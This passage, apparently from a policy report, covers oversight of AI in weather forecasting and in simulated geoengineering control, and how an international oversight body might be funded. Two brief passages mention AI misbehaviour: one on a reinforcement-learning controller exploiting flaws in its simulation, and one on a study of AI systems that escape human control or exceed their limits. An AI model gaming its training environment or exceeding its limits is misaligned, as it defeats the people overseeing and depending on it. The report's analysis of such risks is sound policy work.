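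AIFS also depends on the older system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models rely mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for training and on analyses from the IFS. The two systems therefore lack the independence that Butler and Finelli wanted in backups. If a satellite sends faulty readings and the analysis accepts them, AIFS and the IFS both start from an inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere, so agreement between their forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

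### From forecast to warning

In most countries the national weather service issues official warnings, and its forecasters treat AI forecasts as advisory. They compare the AI's output with physics-based models, radar and their knowledge of the local terrain, then decide whether to issue a warning. A mayor or a civil protection agency then decides whether to close roads or evacuate people.

The same forecast can justify different decisions. If closing a harbour costs €1 million and a storm would do €10 million of damage to an open one, closing it is worthwhile when the probability of the storm is above 10%. A factory that would lose €1 million by shutting down and €2 million by staying open in the storm should shut down only when the probability is above 50%. The model supplies the probability, but people should weigh the costs and any lives at stake. Their decision does not affect whether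 the storm arrives or how strong it is.

A forecast can still do a good deal of harm, for example if people stay at home because a model understated a flood. Forecasts can also feed into closed-loop control of other systems, such as power grids, where balancing software uses predictions of wind and sunshine. If the operators of several connected grids relied on the same AI forecast, one error could leave all of them short of power at the same time. An overseer of grid controllers should therefore ask where the controllers' forecasts come from.

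### What the WMO does

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) does not license weather models. Under a 2021 policy, its members share core weather observations for free. Neither the IFS, a physics-based model, nor the AIFS, an AI model, could produce a good global forecast without observations from other countries.

In October 2025 an extraordinary session of the WMO's congress backed wider use of AI, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). The congress adopted a call for governments, companies and researchers to work together, which WMO (2025) published that November. In the call, the congress stressed that national weather services should remain the single official voice. This matters more as forecasting becomes cheaper. If a company's app predicts that a cyclone will miss an island while the weather service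 tells residents to evacuate, some will believe the app. The congress also stated in the call that AI should complement existing methods rather than replace them, according to Meteorological Technology International.

The WMO's Executive Council has set up an advisory group on AI and plans technical guidelines for using AI predictions in the network of centres that produce forecasts for its members. WMO also describes a pilot study on forecasting river floods, aimed particularly at places with little capacity of their own. A presentation published by ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, recommends AI for very short-range forecasts in developing countries because it is simple and cheap. Even if the software is cheap, a weather service that relies on it still needs forecasters who can tell when its predictions are wrong.

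Verification, which means comparing forecasts with what happened, is still developing. The ITU presentation describes a project by the Typhoon Committee, a regional body under the WMO and another UN agency, to compare AI forecasts of storm tracks, exchange data and share good practice. WMO (2025) reports that a WMO conference in September 2025 with more than 50 experts, including staff of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, called for coordinated benchmarks. Without common tests, a developer can choose the measure on which its own model does best. The tests should report results for extreme weather separately, since a model can have an excellent average over a year and still miss a deadly storm.

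Weather forecasters get results every day, so they can gather evidence about a model's accuracy much faster than the operator of a nuclear plant can. A ten-day forecast made today can be scored in ten days against observations that many countries share. Any government can therefore find out whether a model is poor, although the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) cannot force it to stop using one.

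### Controlling the climate in a simulation

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most studied form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would release particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometres up. The particles would reflect some sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has done this on a scale that would alter the climate. Climate models show that it could start to lower global temperatures within months, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

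Deciding how much aerosol to inject, and where, is a control problem. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate would respond, so a fixed plan would probably cool the Earth too much or too little. Douglas MacMartin, Ben Kravitz and colleagues therefore used a feedback algorithm in their simulations. It measures the simulated temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the next injection.

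A single target for the whole planet would not be enough, because the tropics could cool too much while the Arctic kept warming. The researchers use three temperature measures, which *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) expresses through three functions of latitude ψ:

- L₀ = 1 gives the global average.
- L₁ = sin ψ is positive in the north and negative in the south, so it captures whether one hemisphere has warmed more than the other.
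- L₂ = ½(3 sin²ψ − 1) runs from −½ at the equator to 1 at the poles, so it captures whether the poles have warmed more than the tropics.

The simulations use injections at 15° and 30° in each hemisphere, which can produce layers of particles that roughly match these three patterns. If the north is too warm compared with the south, the algorithm injects more in the north. If the poles are too warm, it moves injections from 15° towards 30°, because more of the particles drift to high latitudes from there. At the end of each simulated year, it compares all three measures with their targets and sets the following year's amount for each latitude.

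The best-known set of runs is GLENS, which Tilmes and colleagues published in 2018. Its 20 runs simulate 2020 to 2099 under very high greenhouse gas emissions, each from slightly different starting conditions. The controller kept all three measures close to their 2020 levels. It also avoided some side effects, such as uneven cooling and shifts in tropical rain, that occurred in earlier simulations that injected only near the equator. But by the end of the century it was injecting about 50 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991.

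The later ARISE simulations use more moderate emissions, with injection starting in 2035 to hold warming at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. When Henry and colleagues ran the same strategy in two climate models in 2023, the American model met its temperature targets, but considerable Arctic warming remained in the British one. A controller that works well in one model may therefore do worse in another, and nobody knows in advance which model is closer to the real Earth.

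None of these controllers uses AI. They are conventional algorithms of a kind engineers have used in factories for about a century, and an inspector could read the whole rule on one page. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) takes another conventional approach. It defines mathematically what the injections should achieve, then derives the best schedule from a simple climate model.

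### A small controller, worked through

Suppose that a controller has only one target, the global temperature, and follows this rule (the numbers are invented):

injection = 10 × this year's error + 5 × the sum of all errors so far

In the first year the Earth is 0.2 degrees above the target. The sum of errors is also 0.2, so the controller outputs 10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3 units. In the second year the error falls to 0.1 and the sum rises to 0.3, so the controller outputs 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 units.

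If the error is zero in the third year, the controller still orders 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units. The particles are still needed because the greenhouse gases remain in the air and the Earth would warm again without the particles. If 1.5 units is too little, the temperature rises and the sum grows, so the controller orders more until the error disappears. Natural swings such as El Niño can shift the global temperature by a tenth of a degree or more in a year, and if the two multipliers were very large, the controller would change its order sharply in response to every swing.

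An engineer can test whether this controller reaches its target by running it in many climate models, giving it faulty readings and simulating a volcanic eruption in the tenth year. This is a technical question that a competent international body could answer with tests much like those a regulator runs on a grid controller.

But no test can determine what the target should be. If governments had set it 0.1 degrees higher, the error in the first year would have been 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the controller would have ordered 1.5 units instead of 3. The software would work equally well in both cases. A country that suffers from extreme heat may want the lower target, while one that expects longer growing seasons from some warming may want the higher one.

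The formula also has no term for rain. In 2019 Simpson and colleagues examined rainfall in the GLENS simulations late in the century, when the controller was still holding temperatures near their targets. In India, monsoon rain decreased, soils dried out, and monsoon failures became about twice as likely as they are today. In many other regions, the injections largely prevented the drying that warming would have caused. These results come from one model with very large injections, and Lazard notes that models disagree in some regions about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Even so, a controller can meet all its temperature targets while a country loses its harvest to changes in rainfall that the formula leaves out.

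Programmers could add the monsoon to the targets, but they would then have to decide how to weigh a failed monsoon in India against a drought in the Sahel, which is a question for governments. A controller with four injection latitudes also has only four amounts to adjust, so in general it can meet at most four independent targets. No algorithm could give nearly 200 countries the rainfall each of them wants.

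### Proposals to use reinforcement learning

A few researchers have suggested using AI to plan stratospheric aerosol injection. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, argue that existing research controls too few variables. They warn that naive injection could have catastrophic regional effects and provoke serious conflicts between states. They propose training a neural network by trial and error to choose among many more possible injections, with a reward function that scores the results. Running a full climate model for every trial would take too long, so they suggest training a faster network to imitate HadCM3, a British climate model.

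*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) cites an early attempt of this kind and suggests that reinforcement learning could help fine-tune where and when to release particles. It quotes MacMartin and Kravitz, who call the practical task "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered". These are research ideas. Reinforcement learning has not replaced the conventional controllers, and there is no AI system for an agency to inspect.

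An AI controller might protect rainfall better than one limited to four fixed latitudes, because it could choose from more latitudes, heights and seasons. The political problem would remain, because somebody would still have to write the reward function. If that function assigns a numerical value to each country's harvest, governments can at least read the values and argue about them. But the trained network would be much harder to interpret than the formula above.

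Testing would be a greater obstacle. The network could not make its early mistakes on the real planet, so it would have to learn in simulation, where it might exploit a flaw in the simulated atmosphere. Operators also could not pool experience as waterworks could, because there is only one atmosphere. By the same calculation as for the waterworks, thirty years without a serious failure would give 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once every ten years on average.

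### If the injections stop

A primer for policymakers from the Carnegie Endowment describes termination shock as a rapid rise in temperature after solar geoengineering stops suddenly without large emission cuts. It happens because the injected particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If injections were offsetting one degree of warming, most of it could return in a decade or so. The Earth currently warms by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 degrees per decade, so plants, animals and farmers would have to adapt several times faster than now.

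Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is easier to avoid than many people assume. Temperatures would not jump during the first few months of an interruption, so there would be time to resume, and several countries would probably have the means and a strong reason to do so. Spare aircraft in different parts of the world would protect against a single disaster. This argument is persuasive for an accident or an attack on one airfield, but less so for a world war or an economic collapse, when the countries with spare aircraft might have other priorities.

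A software failure is one of the less likely causes. If the controller broke down, the operators could repeat last year's injections for several months or calculate new ones by hand, whereas a grid operator with a faulty controller has only minutes to respond. The operators would be less able to manage without the controller if it were a neural network that adjusted thousands of releases a week and nobody kept a simple rule as a backup.

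An overseeing body would have to ensure that separate countries kept aircraft and material ready and practised taking over, and that funding did not depend on one government's annual budget. It would also need a plan for ending the programme, which would take far longer than stopping a grid controller. The body would have to reduce the injections over at least a hundred years for one degree of hidden warming to return at no more than 0.1 degrees per decade, which is longer than the WMO or any of the three other sector agencies has existed.

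### Proving who caused a drought

Suppose injections begin and a country has three dry years in a row. Its government blames the programme, while the operators attribute the drought to natural variation. Unlike the fumes from the Trail smelter, the particles spread around the whole planet, and the country may have had similar droughts before.

A rough calculation shows how long it can take to detect a change in rainfall. If rainfall normally varies by about 10% from year to year, the average of n years has a standard error of 10/√n per cent. Two standard errors is a common threshold for treating a change as real, so a 5% reduction would take (2 × 10/5)² = 16 years to reach it, and a 2% reduction would take 100 years. Even then, a real reduction of that size would pass the test only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that scientists know the old average exactly and that nothing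 else affects rainfall, although greenhouse gases would be changing it too.

Scientists can get an earlier answer by comparing simulations with and without the injections. They already use this method to estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave, sometimes within days. For rainfall, the results would often be disputed. GLENS needed 20 runs partly to separate the effect of the injections from chance, but only one real-world outcome can be observed. Lazard attributes the uncertainty partly to differences in how models represent the climate and partly to natural fluctuations that research cannot remove. Lawyers for each side could therefore choose the model that best supports their case.

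A body that judged whether aerosol injections had caused a drought or flood would need detailed observations from well before the first injection, a public record of every release, and advance agreement on which models to use. It should not also run the injections, since it would then be judging its own work. Governments could avoid some disputes by paying any country whose rainfall fell below an agreed level, whatever the cause. This would help farmers quickly, but the programme would then pay for many natural droughts, and crops lost to floods would need a separate rule.

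### Three positions on governance

Governments disagree about whether anyone should develop solar geoengineering. The subject became more pressing in November 2026, when the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without adopting its main decision. The draft decision had acknowledged that warming would probably exceed 1.5°C within a few years.

The best reason for a new international authority is that all countries share one global temperature. Suppose country A sets its controller to limit warming to 1.0 degrees and country B sets its controller to 1.5. At 1.3 degrees, A keeps injecting particles into the stratosphere. B stops, but it has no practical way to remove A's particles, so the temperature settles at A's target. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. Cooling the planet may be cheap enough for one country to do alone, so whoever wants the most cooling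 can impose it on everyone else. Only a body whose decisions bound all states capable of doing this could choose a common target and enforce it. But those states would have to give it more power than they have given any existing agency, and an authority with its own aircraft and staff would have an interest in continuing the programme.

Existing treaties and the UN Environment Assembly have the advantage that nearly every country already belongs to them. In decision X/33 in 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, now 196, invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. The convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page refers to this decision. The invitation is not binding, though people often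 call it a moratorium, and the United States is not a party to the convention. Very few governments answered a request to report what they had done about it, according to a later decision on InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering* page.

The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reports that they had to drop a paragraph expressing deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments because Saudi Arabia objected. One government can block text because the parties decide by consensus. At their next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, the parties spent much of their time on how to pay for protecting nature, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Lazard records that the Environment Assembly, where the United States does have a seat, adopted neither of two proposed resolutions on the subject.

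The European Union favours stronger restrictions within this system. On 21 April 2026 the Council of the EU called for a moratorium on deployment that would reinforce the 2010 decision, as Church (2026) reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*. Three weeks later, a working paper from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but described further research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent.

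Supporters of a non-use agreement think both positions concede too much. Church, of the Center for International Environmental Law, wants a permanent ban and points to decisions by African ministers and growing support among Pacific island states. The most rigorous case is the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), by Wewerinke-Singh and a group of fellow lawyers and scientists. The paper argues that precaution is part of the due diligence states owe one another, and that it ordinarily requires them to hold off on an activity until evidence shows the risks are acceptable. Small experiments cannot show how the whole climate would respond, and full deployment would show it only once people and ecosystems were already suffering the consequences. The paper concludes that states should not develop the technology because they cannot safely get the evidence needed to justify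 it.

This is a strong argument against outdoor experiments presented as proof of safety, but a weaker one against research that could reveal a danger. A small release can show how particles clump together even if researchers cannot use it to predict the monsoon. The greater difficulty is that warming also harms people. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for the British parliament, mentions research suggesting that some methods, alongside other climate policies, might reduce risk globally while increasing it in some regions. A ban would protect people in those regions but deny others the possible benefit. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would answer that geoengineering makes it easier to keep burning fossil fuels, so the benefit may never come.

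A non-use agreement would also need the simplest overseeing body, because that body would not have to choose a temperature, audit a controller or settle claims about rain. Satellites already monitor particles in the air, and a programme large enough to cool the Earth would be hard to hide from them. They could easily miss a test with a few kilograms of material, but such a test would do little direct harm.

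Church, POST, and Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues disagree about who may intervene in the climate, but AI plays no part in their arguments, and the disagreement would be much the same whatever software was used. AI does come up in the technical proposals of 2019, which largely leave the choice of target to others. A body set up to check AI should therefore not decide whether to cool the planet, although its engineers could help test a controller if governments ever decided to use one.

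### Companies in the field

Private companies are acting before governments agree. Make Sunsets, an American company, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to customers. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate. After the company launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust Solutions, a more ambitious Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particle and raised $60 million in 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) covers a private meeting at which researchers, advocates and funders discussed intervening in the climate.

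POST puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone. POST's contributors were concerned that no dedicated, binding international framework governs this research, though laws on particular places or substances may apply. Britain opposes deployment but is funding five small outdoor experiments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 to test whether their rules would work under conditions that include commercial pressure.

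A company that earned money for every tonne of particles it released would profit from a lower temperature target, and its investors would expect a return. This would be true even if, as the company can reasonably argue, it is only developing a tool and governments will decide whether to use it. An overseeing body should therefore give the company no role in choosing the target or in the temperature measurements that determine the next order. The body would also need to know exactly what the particles are made of, because a country that suspected them of causing a drought could not investigate properly if their composition were a trade secret.

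## Paying for oversight with dues, fees and levies

An oversight body needs income, and whoever provides it may gain influence over the body's decisions. How much that matters depends partly on how much money the body needs, which is less than one might expect from the size of the industries involved.

### What the existing agencies cost

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) provides CAD 376.6 million over three years, and IMO adopted a two-year budget of £87.4 million. The table includes the UK AI Security Institute, a national body that mainly tests frontier models, for scale. The dollar figures use round exchange rates.

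| Body | Regular budget for one year | In US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million (2026) | About 510 million | About 2,500 |
| ICAO | CAD 120.1 million (2026) | About 87 million | 566.5 |
| IMO | £43.4 million (2026) | About 58 million | 270 posts |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | About 88 million | More than 100 technical staff |

The IAEA costs much more than the others because it inspects. Nuclear verification takes €171.4 million, or 39%, of its 2026 operating budget. Its inspectors carry out roughly 3,000 field checks a year, at about €57,000 each including laboratories, cameras and office staff. Nuclear safety and security together get only €42.8 million. ICAO and the IMO audit governments, which costs much less than counting nuclear material.

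Helping poorer states is a separate expense from safety work, and often a larger one. The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million in 2026 for technical cooperation, which provides members with training, equipment and advice. That is three times the amount in its regular budget for safety and security.

Compensation is different because the need for it arises all at once. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the 2025 Iberian blackout at about €1.6 billion, which is more than three and a half years of the IAEA's regular budget. An agency that paid such claims from its ordinary income would have to collect far too much in quiet years or stop its other work after an accident. It makes more sense to keep compensation in a separate fund, as states do for oil spills.

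The small cross-sector body that would register models, collect incident reports and warn operators would need much less money. The IMO's regular budget is about £160,000 per post and ICAO's is about CAD 212,000 per staff member, so a body with 100 staff would cost between $15 million and $21 million a year. That includes a 24-hour warning desk, which needs five or six people to fill each position. If the body also carried out 200 site inspections a year at the IAEA's average cost, it would need another $13 million. The total of about $35 million may be too low, since engineers who understand neural networks can earn far more at an AI company than at the United Nations, but even if the total were 50% higher, the body would cost less than the IMO.

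### Four sources of money

| Source | Who pays | Who can withhold payment | What influence the payer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Member states, under an agreed formula | Any state, though it may lose its vote after long arrears | Large contributors can hold down the whole budget |
| Certification fees | Companies that apply for approval | Only a company willing to go without the certificate | Pressure for quick decisions, and more if the company can choose its certifier |
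| Levies | Companies or customers in a defined activity | A company that breaks the law, or a state that does not apply the levy | Little if governments set the rate |
| Voluntary gifts | States, foundations and companies | Any donor, at any time | A say in which projects go ahead |

Assessed contributions provide most of the regular budget at the IMO, ICAO and the IAEA, including 88.9% at ICAO. The IMO sets each country's contribution mainly by the tonnage of its merchant fleet. ICAO combines national income with the country's share of air traffic, and the IAEA largely follows the UN scale, which depends on the size of each economy.

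States pay some international bodies more reliably than others. The IMO collected 97.96% of its 2024 contributions, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). In May 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's budget committee that €124.2 million in regular contributions was outstanding, an increase it called unprecedented (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*). That is about 28% of a year's assessment. Member states owed the United Nations $1.586 billion in December 2025, and its 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

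Governments can also weaken an agency by holding down its budget, even if they pay their dues in full. The IAEA's staff proposed a 3.8% increase in each of 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices, but member states agreed to no increase, which cut €51 million from the plans for the two years. ICAO calculated that its full business plan would cost CAD 703.5 million, nearly twice its regular budget. After it ranked its projects by priority, it was still short CAD 89.6 million. Member states covered CAD 18.9 million of that with a one-time payment that will not count towards the next budget. A frozen budget would weaken an AI agency faster than either of these, because the specialists it needs are in such high demand.

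Certification fees suit approvals like EASA's. An aircraft maker pays for the work of assessing its design, and these fees and charges bring in more than half of EASA's income. The EU budget helps to pay for tasks that have no applicant, such as writing rules. For a grid controller, an hourly fee would also be useful because a developer with poor records of its training data would pay for the extra hours an assessor needed to understand them. But fee income falls when applications fall, even if the systems already in use need just as much attention, and accident investigations have no applicant to charge. An international body that left approval to national regulators could not charge for certificates either. ICAO is in that position, and expects to earn CAD 8.9 million a year for its budget by selling products and services.

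Voluntary gifts are the least dependable source of funding, yet they pay for some important work. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 gives nuclear security €7.3 million and lists another €43 million of activities that can go ahead only if donors fund them, so about 85% of the programme depends on donations. ICAO receives about CAD 15 million a year in voluntary contributions, CAD 10 million in staff paid by others, and CAD 28 million in the use of buildings from host states. The aircraft makers Airbus and Boeing were among those that promised resources at its 2025 Assembly, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief*. ICAO writes the standards on which national certificates for their aircraft depend, though it does not certify the aircraft itself.

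### How the oil-spill funds collect their money

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are the most useful precedent for a levy. Governments run them with money from companies that receive oil by sea. The main one, the 1992 Fund, covers damage above the shipowner's liability limit. States that want more cover can also join a Supplementary Fund.

IOPC Funds (2025) describe how the collection works. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state during a calendar year has to contribute. Each government reports the names of these receivers and their tonnages. The member states, meeting in the fund's assembly, then decide how much money the fund needs, and every receiver pays in proportion to its oil:

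payment = (receiver's tonnes ÷ all receivers' tonnes) × sum needed

The 1992 Fund decided in November 2025 to collect £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Receivers had taken in 1,445,223,684 tonnes of oil in 2024, so the charge was £0.0055355 per tonne. The Fund also collected £26.5 million for three large spills. A refinery that had received ten million tonnes in each of the relevant years would have paid about £236,000 in total, on oil worth several billion dollars a year.

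For a large spill, the fund charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before it happened, so a company cannot reduce its bill by importing less afterward. When the fund has settled all the claims, it returns any surplus with interest. It collected £118 million after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 and later returned £51.2 million.

The shipowner and the 1992 Fund together pay at most 203 million special drawing rights in compensation. This unit is based on five major currencies, and the limit came to about £208 million in December 2025. The Supplementary Fund raises the total to 750 million, or about £767 million. States created it after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, when the earlier limit left only €171.5 million for damage that Spanish courts later put at more than €1.5 billion. A large guarantee like this can cost very little until there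 is a claim on it. The Supplementary Fund has asked for contributions only twice, in 2006 and 2017, for a total of £2.9 million to cover administration.

Receivers pay the fund directly, and if they default, their government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay. The fund charges interest on late payments (IOPC Funds (2023)). If a government fails to report its oil, the fund estimates the missing tonnage when it sets the charge (IOPC Funds (2021)). The Supplementary Fund can also withhold compensation for a spill in a country that has not filed its reports. This would be a good rule for an AI fund to copy because it needs no court or inspector and would give governments a reason to report before anything went wrong.

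The Supplementary Fund requires contributions from every member state as though it had received at least a million tonnes of oil. If a state's companies received less, the state pays the difference, as ten states had to for 2024 (IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026)). This stops countries that receive little oil from getting cover without paying for it.

The funds are less successful at encouraging caution. A refinery pays the same per tonne whatever the condition of the tankers it hires. According to the Ship-source Oil Pollution Fund's *Contribution System*, a national fund pays the contribution for Canada's oil companies, which have not paid into that fund since 1976 because it already has enough money. Large payers have also bargained over their share. Japan received 31.64% of the oil that counted for the Supplementary Fund's 2006 levy, but the treaty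 limited its share of the bill to 20%, and companies elsewhere paid the rest. The limit ended in 2010, once enough other countries had joined.

### Air tickets and ships' emissions

France introduced a "solidarity" charge on air tickets in 2006 to help pay for Unitaid, an organisation that widens access to treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Passengers leaving France paid €1 for a short economy flight and up to €40 for a long one in business or first class. About ten countries adopted a similar charge, though no treaty required it. Each government taxed flights from its own airports and decided how much to pass on, so a few countries could start without waiting for others.

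That freedom also makes the income insecure. In March 2025 France raised the charge on a short economy flight from €2.63 to €7.40, mainly to reduce its budget deficit, so a smaller share of the revenue went to the tax's original purpose. A safety body that relied on a national tax would face the same risk whenever the government needed money.

The IMO has tried, so far without success, to create a compulsory global charge. Its draft Net-Zero Framework of April 2025 would make ships pay for greenhouse gases above a limit that tightens over time, at $100 or $380 a tonne depending on how far they exceed it. Analysts expected this to raise around $10 billion a year. The money would go into cleaner fuels and technology, rewards for low-emission ships and help for developing countries, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026); none of it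 was meant for safety inspections.

In October 2025, after the United States threatened tariffs, governments voted by 57 to 49 to postpone adopting the IMO's Net-Zero Framework for a year (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025)). They met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the closing session approved a new text that weakens the earlier measures. But delegates did not adopt any rules, and they put off choosing between a fee and an alternative until 2027 (ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)). According to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, a carbon price is not expected before 2029.

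The amount helps explain the resistance. Ten billion dollars is about 170 times the IMO's annual budget, and a charge of that size would change which fuels people buy. A levy to pay for a few hundred inspectors would not threaten anyone's main product, but governments that reject any international tax on principle might still oppose it.

Several delegations argued that compulsory payments do not belong in the part of the pollution treaty that the IMO wanted to amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Anyone proposing that ICAO or the IMO collect an AI levy would have to expect the same argument. The oil-spill funds avoid this objection because their treaties state who must pay and how to calculate the amount.

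Opponents have also offered substitutes. Saudi Arabia proposed letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions, and the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme. An AI developer could similarly offer to spend the money on its own safety research. That research might be valuable, but the arrangement would leave the overseer without an income and let the developer choose which questions to study.

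### Charges proposed for AI

Most AI charges proposed so far would not pay for safety oversight. The best-known is a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that about 3% of the revenue from using AI models could go to governments for redistribution.

In a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell proposes an international token tax, mainly to replace the income tax and payroll contributions that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. According to The National, he expects the tax to require continuous audits of AI companies. Britain would find it hard to demand these audits alone because the largest developers are in the United States and China, and British firms might suffer if foreign competitors paid no such tax. If a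 token tax proved impossible, Ansell suggests taxing AI companies' "unearned rents", roughly the profits beyond what a competitive market would allow. The revenue from either tax would go into general budgets.

A token tax would also miss the systems that matter most here. K-water's dosing models and Swissgrid's autopilot do not write text for customers, so neither has a token bill to tax. Auditors might therefore learn how much text a chatbot produced without learning who controls the chlorine in a city's water.

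The Global Solidarity Levies Task Force is a group of countries that looks for new taxes on polluting activities. In a 2025 interview, its co-lead Laurence Tubiana said governments should consider a levy on AI to fund climate action because AI uses so much energy, but conceded that companies might move their data centres to avoid one (e-mc2.gr's *Tax on AI and crypto could fund climate action*). The task force has made more progress with aviation. Eight countries, including France, Spain, Kenya and Barbados, agreed in June 2025 to work towards charges on premium tickets and private jets. At the climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, the task force urged countries to explore levies on polluting sectors such as shipping. It has not published a rate or a collection method for an AI levy.

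António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a Global Fund on AI of about $3 billion, nearly six times the IAEA's annual regular budget. Voluntary contributions would pay to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, but none of the money is for inspections. The fund could still improve safety indirectly, for instance by training staff at a small maritime administration that cannot evaluate a retrained model. Donors would have to ask for such training specifically, since a government with a limited grant might well prefer to train programmers.

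In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international group, independent of AI developers, to look for signs that AI systems are operating outside human control. They call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable step anyone could take, and think philanthropists could pay for a start now. They focus mainly on frontier AI, but in one of their two scenarios an institution legitimately installs an AI system that then exceeds its limits, which could happen in a control room. Philanthropists can act faster than parliaments, but they can also lose interest. Several large donors to AI safety made their money in technology and hold shares in AI companies, so foundation money is not always independent of the industry.

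### Two levies worked through

If governments imposed a 0.1% levy on AI companies' revenue, $100 billion of revenue would bring in $100 million a year. That is more than ICAO's regular budget and almost twice the IMO's, but only about a fifth of the IAEA's.

Another option is a levy of one US cent per megawatt-hour of electricity. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours (30 billion megawatt-hours) a year, so the levy would raise about $300 million. That would fund ICAO, the IMO and the UK AI Security Institute together, with about $67 million left over, but it would cover only about 60% of the IAEA's regular budget.

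Both rates are much higher than a small cross-sector body needs. Governments could raise $35 million by taking 0.035% of the AI revenue or by charging about an eighth of a cent per megawatt-hour.

Few people would notice either the levy on AI revenue or the charge on electricity. If the developer passed the levy on in full, someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would pay two cents more. At one cent per megawatt-hour, the electricity charge would add three and a half cents a year for a household that uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, and $75,000 for an aluminium smelter that uses 7.5 terawatt-hours. The two charges differ more in who would provide the agency's income. A developer that earned 40% of all AI revenue would provide 40% of the agency's budget and could use that to put pressure on the agency. The electricity charge would come from thousands of utilities, but China generates about a third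 of the world's electricity, so the agency would lose about $100 million a year if China's government refused to collect the charge.

Developers could easily avoid the revenue levy. A software company can include AI in an office package and claim that customers are paying for the spreadsheet, or book the sale in a country that has not joined. Anyone can download an open model for free. Systems that operators build for themselves would be the hardest to tax. Swissgrid's tool grew out of master's theses, so there may never have been an AI sale to tax. A levy on electricity would be much harder to avoid, because utilities already meter it for billing. Factories that generate their own power might escape the levy, and governments would have to agree whether to count that power.

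Neither charge tracks risk very well. A company that sells AI to write advertisements would pay the same rate as one that sells grid controllers. The electricity levy would charge a grid with no AI as much per megawatt-hour as one that AI runs with almost no human supervision, and it would collect very little from waterworks and ports. The oil levy tracks risk somewhat better, since it counts only oil that has travelled by sea and could have spilled.

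Governments could match the charge to the risk by billing each closed-loop installation. Billing 2,000 installations an average of $15,000 each would raise $30 million. The bill could rise with the harm a controller could do abroad, measured, for example, by the number of megawatts it can shift across a border. But an operator could then save money by not registering, or by calling its system supervised instead of closed-loop, which is plausible because the boundary between the two is vague. A warning service works only if its staff know who uses a model, so registration should be free.

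A small body may do better to avoid a new tax and divide its dues according to electricity, much as the IMO uses ship tonnage. A state with 1% of the participants' electricity would pay 1% of the $35 million, or $350,000 a year. It could take the money from taxes or from a charge on its own utilities. No parliament would have to let an international agency tax its citizens, and a group of willing states could begin without the others. Each would pay more if few joined. Members could also still pay late, so the agency should hold at least several months of spending in reserve.

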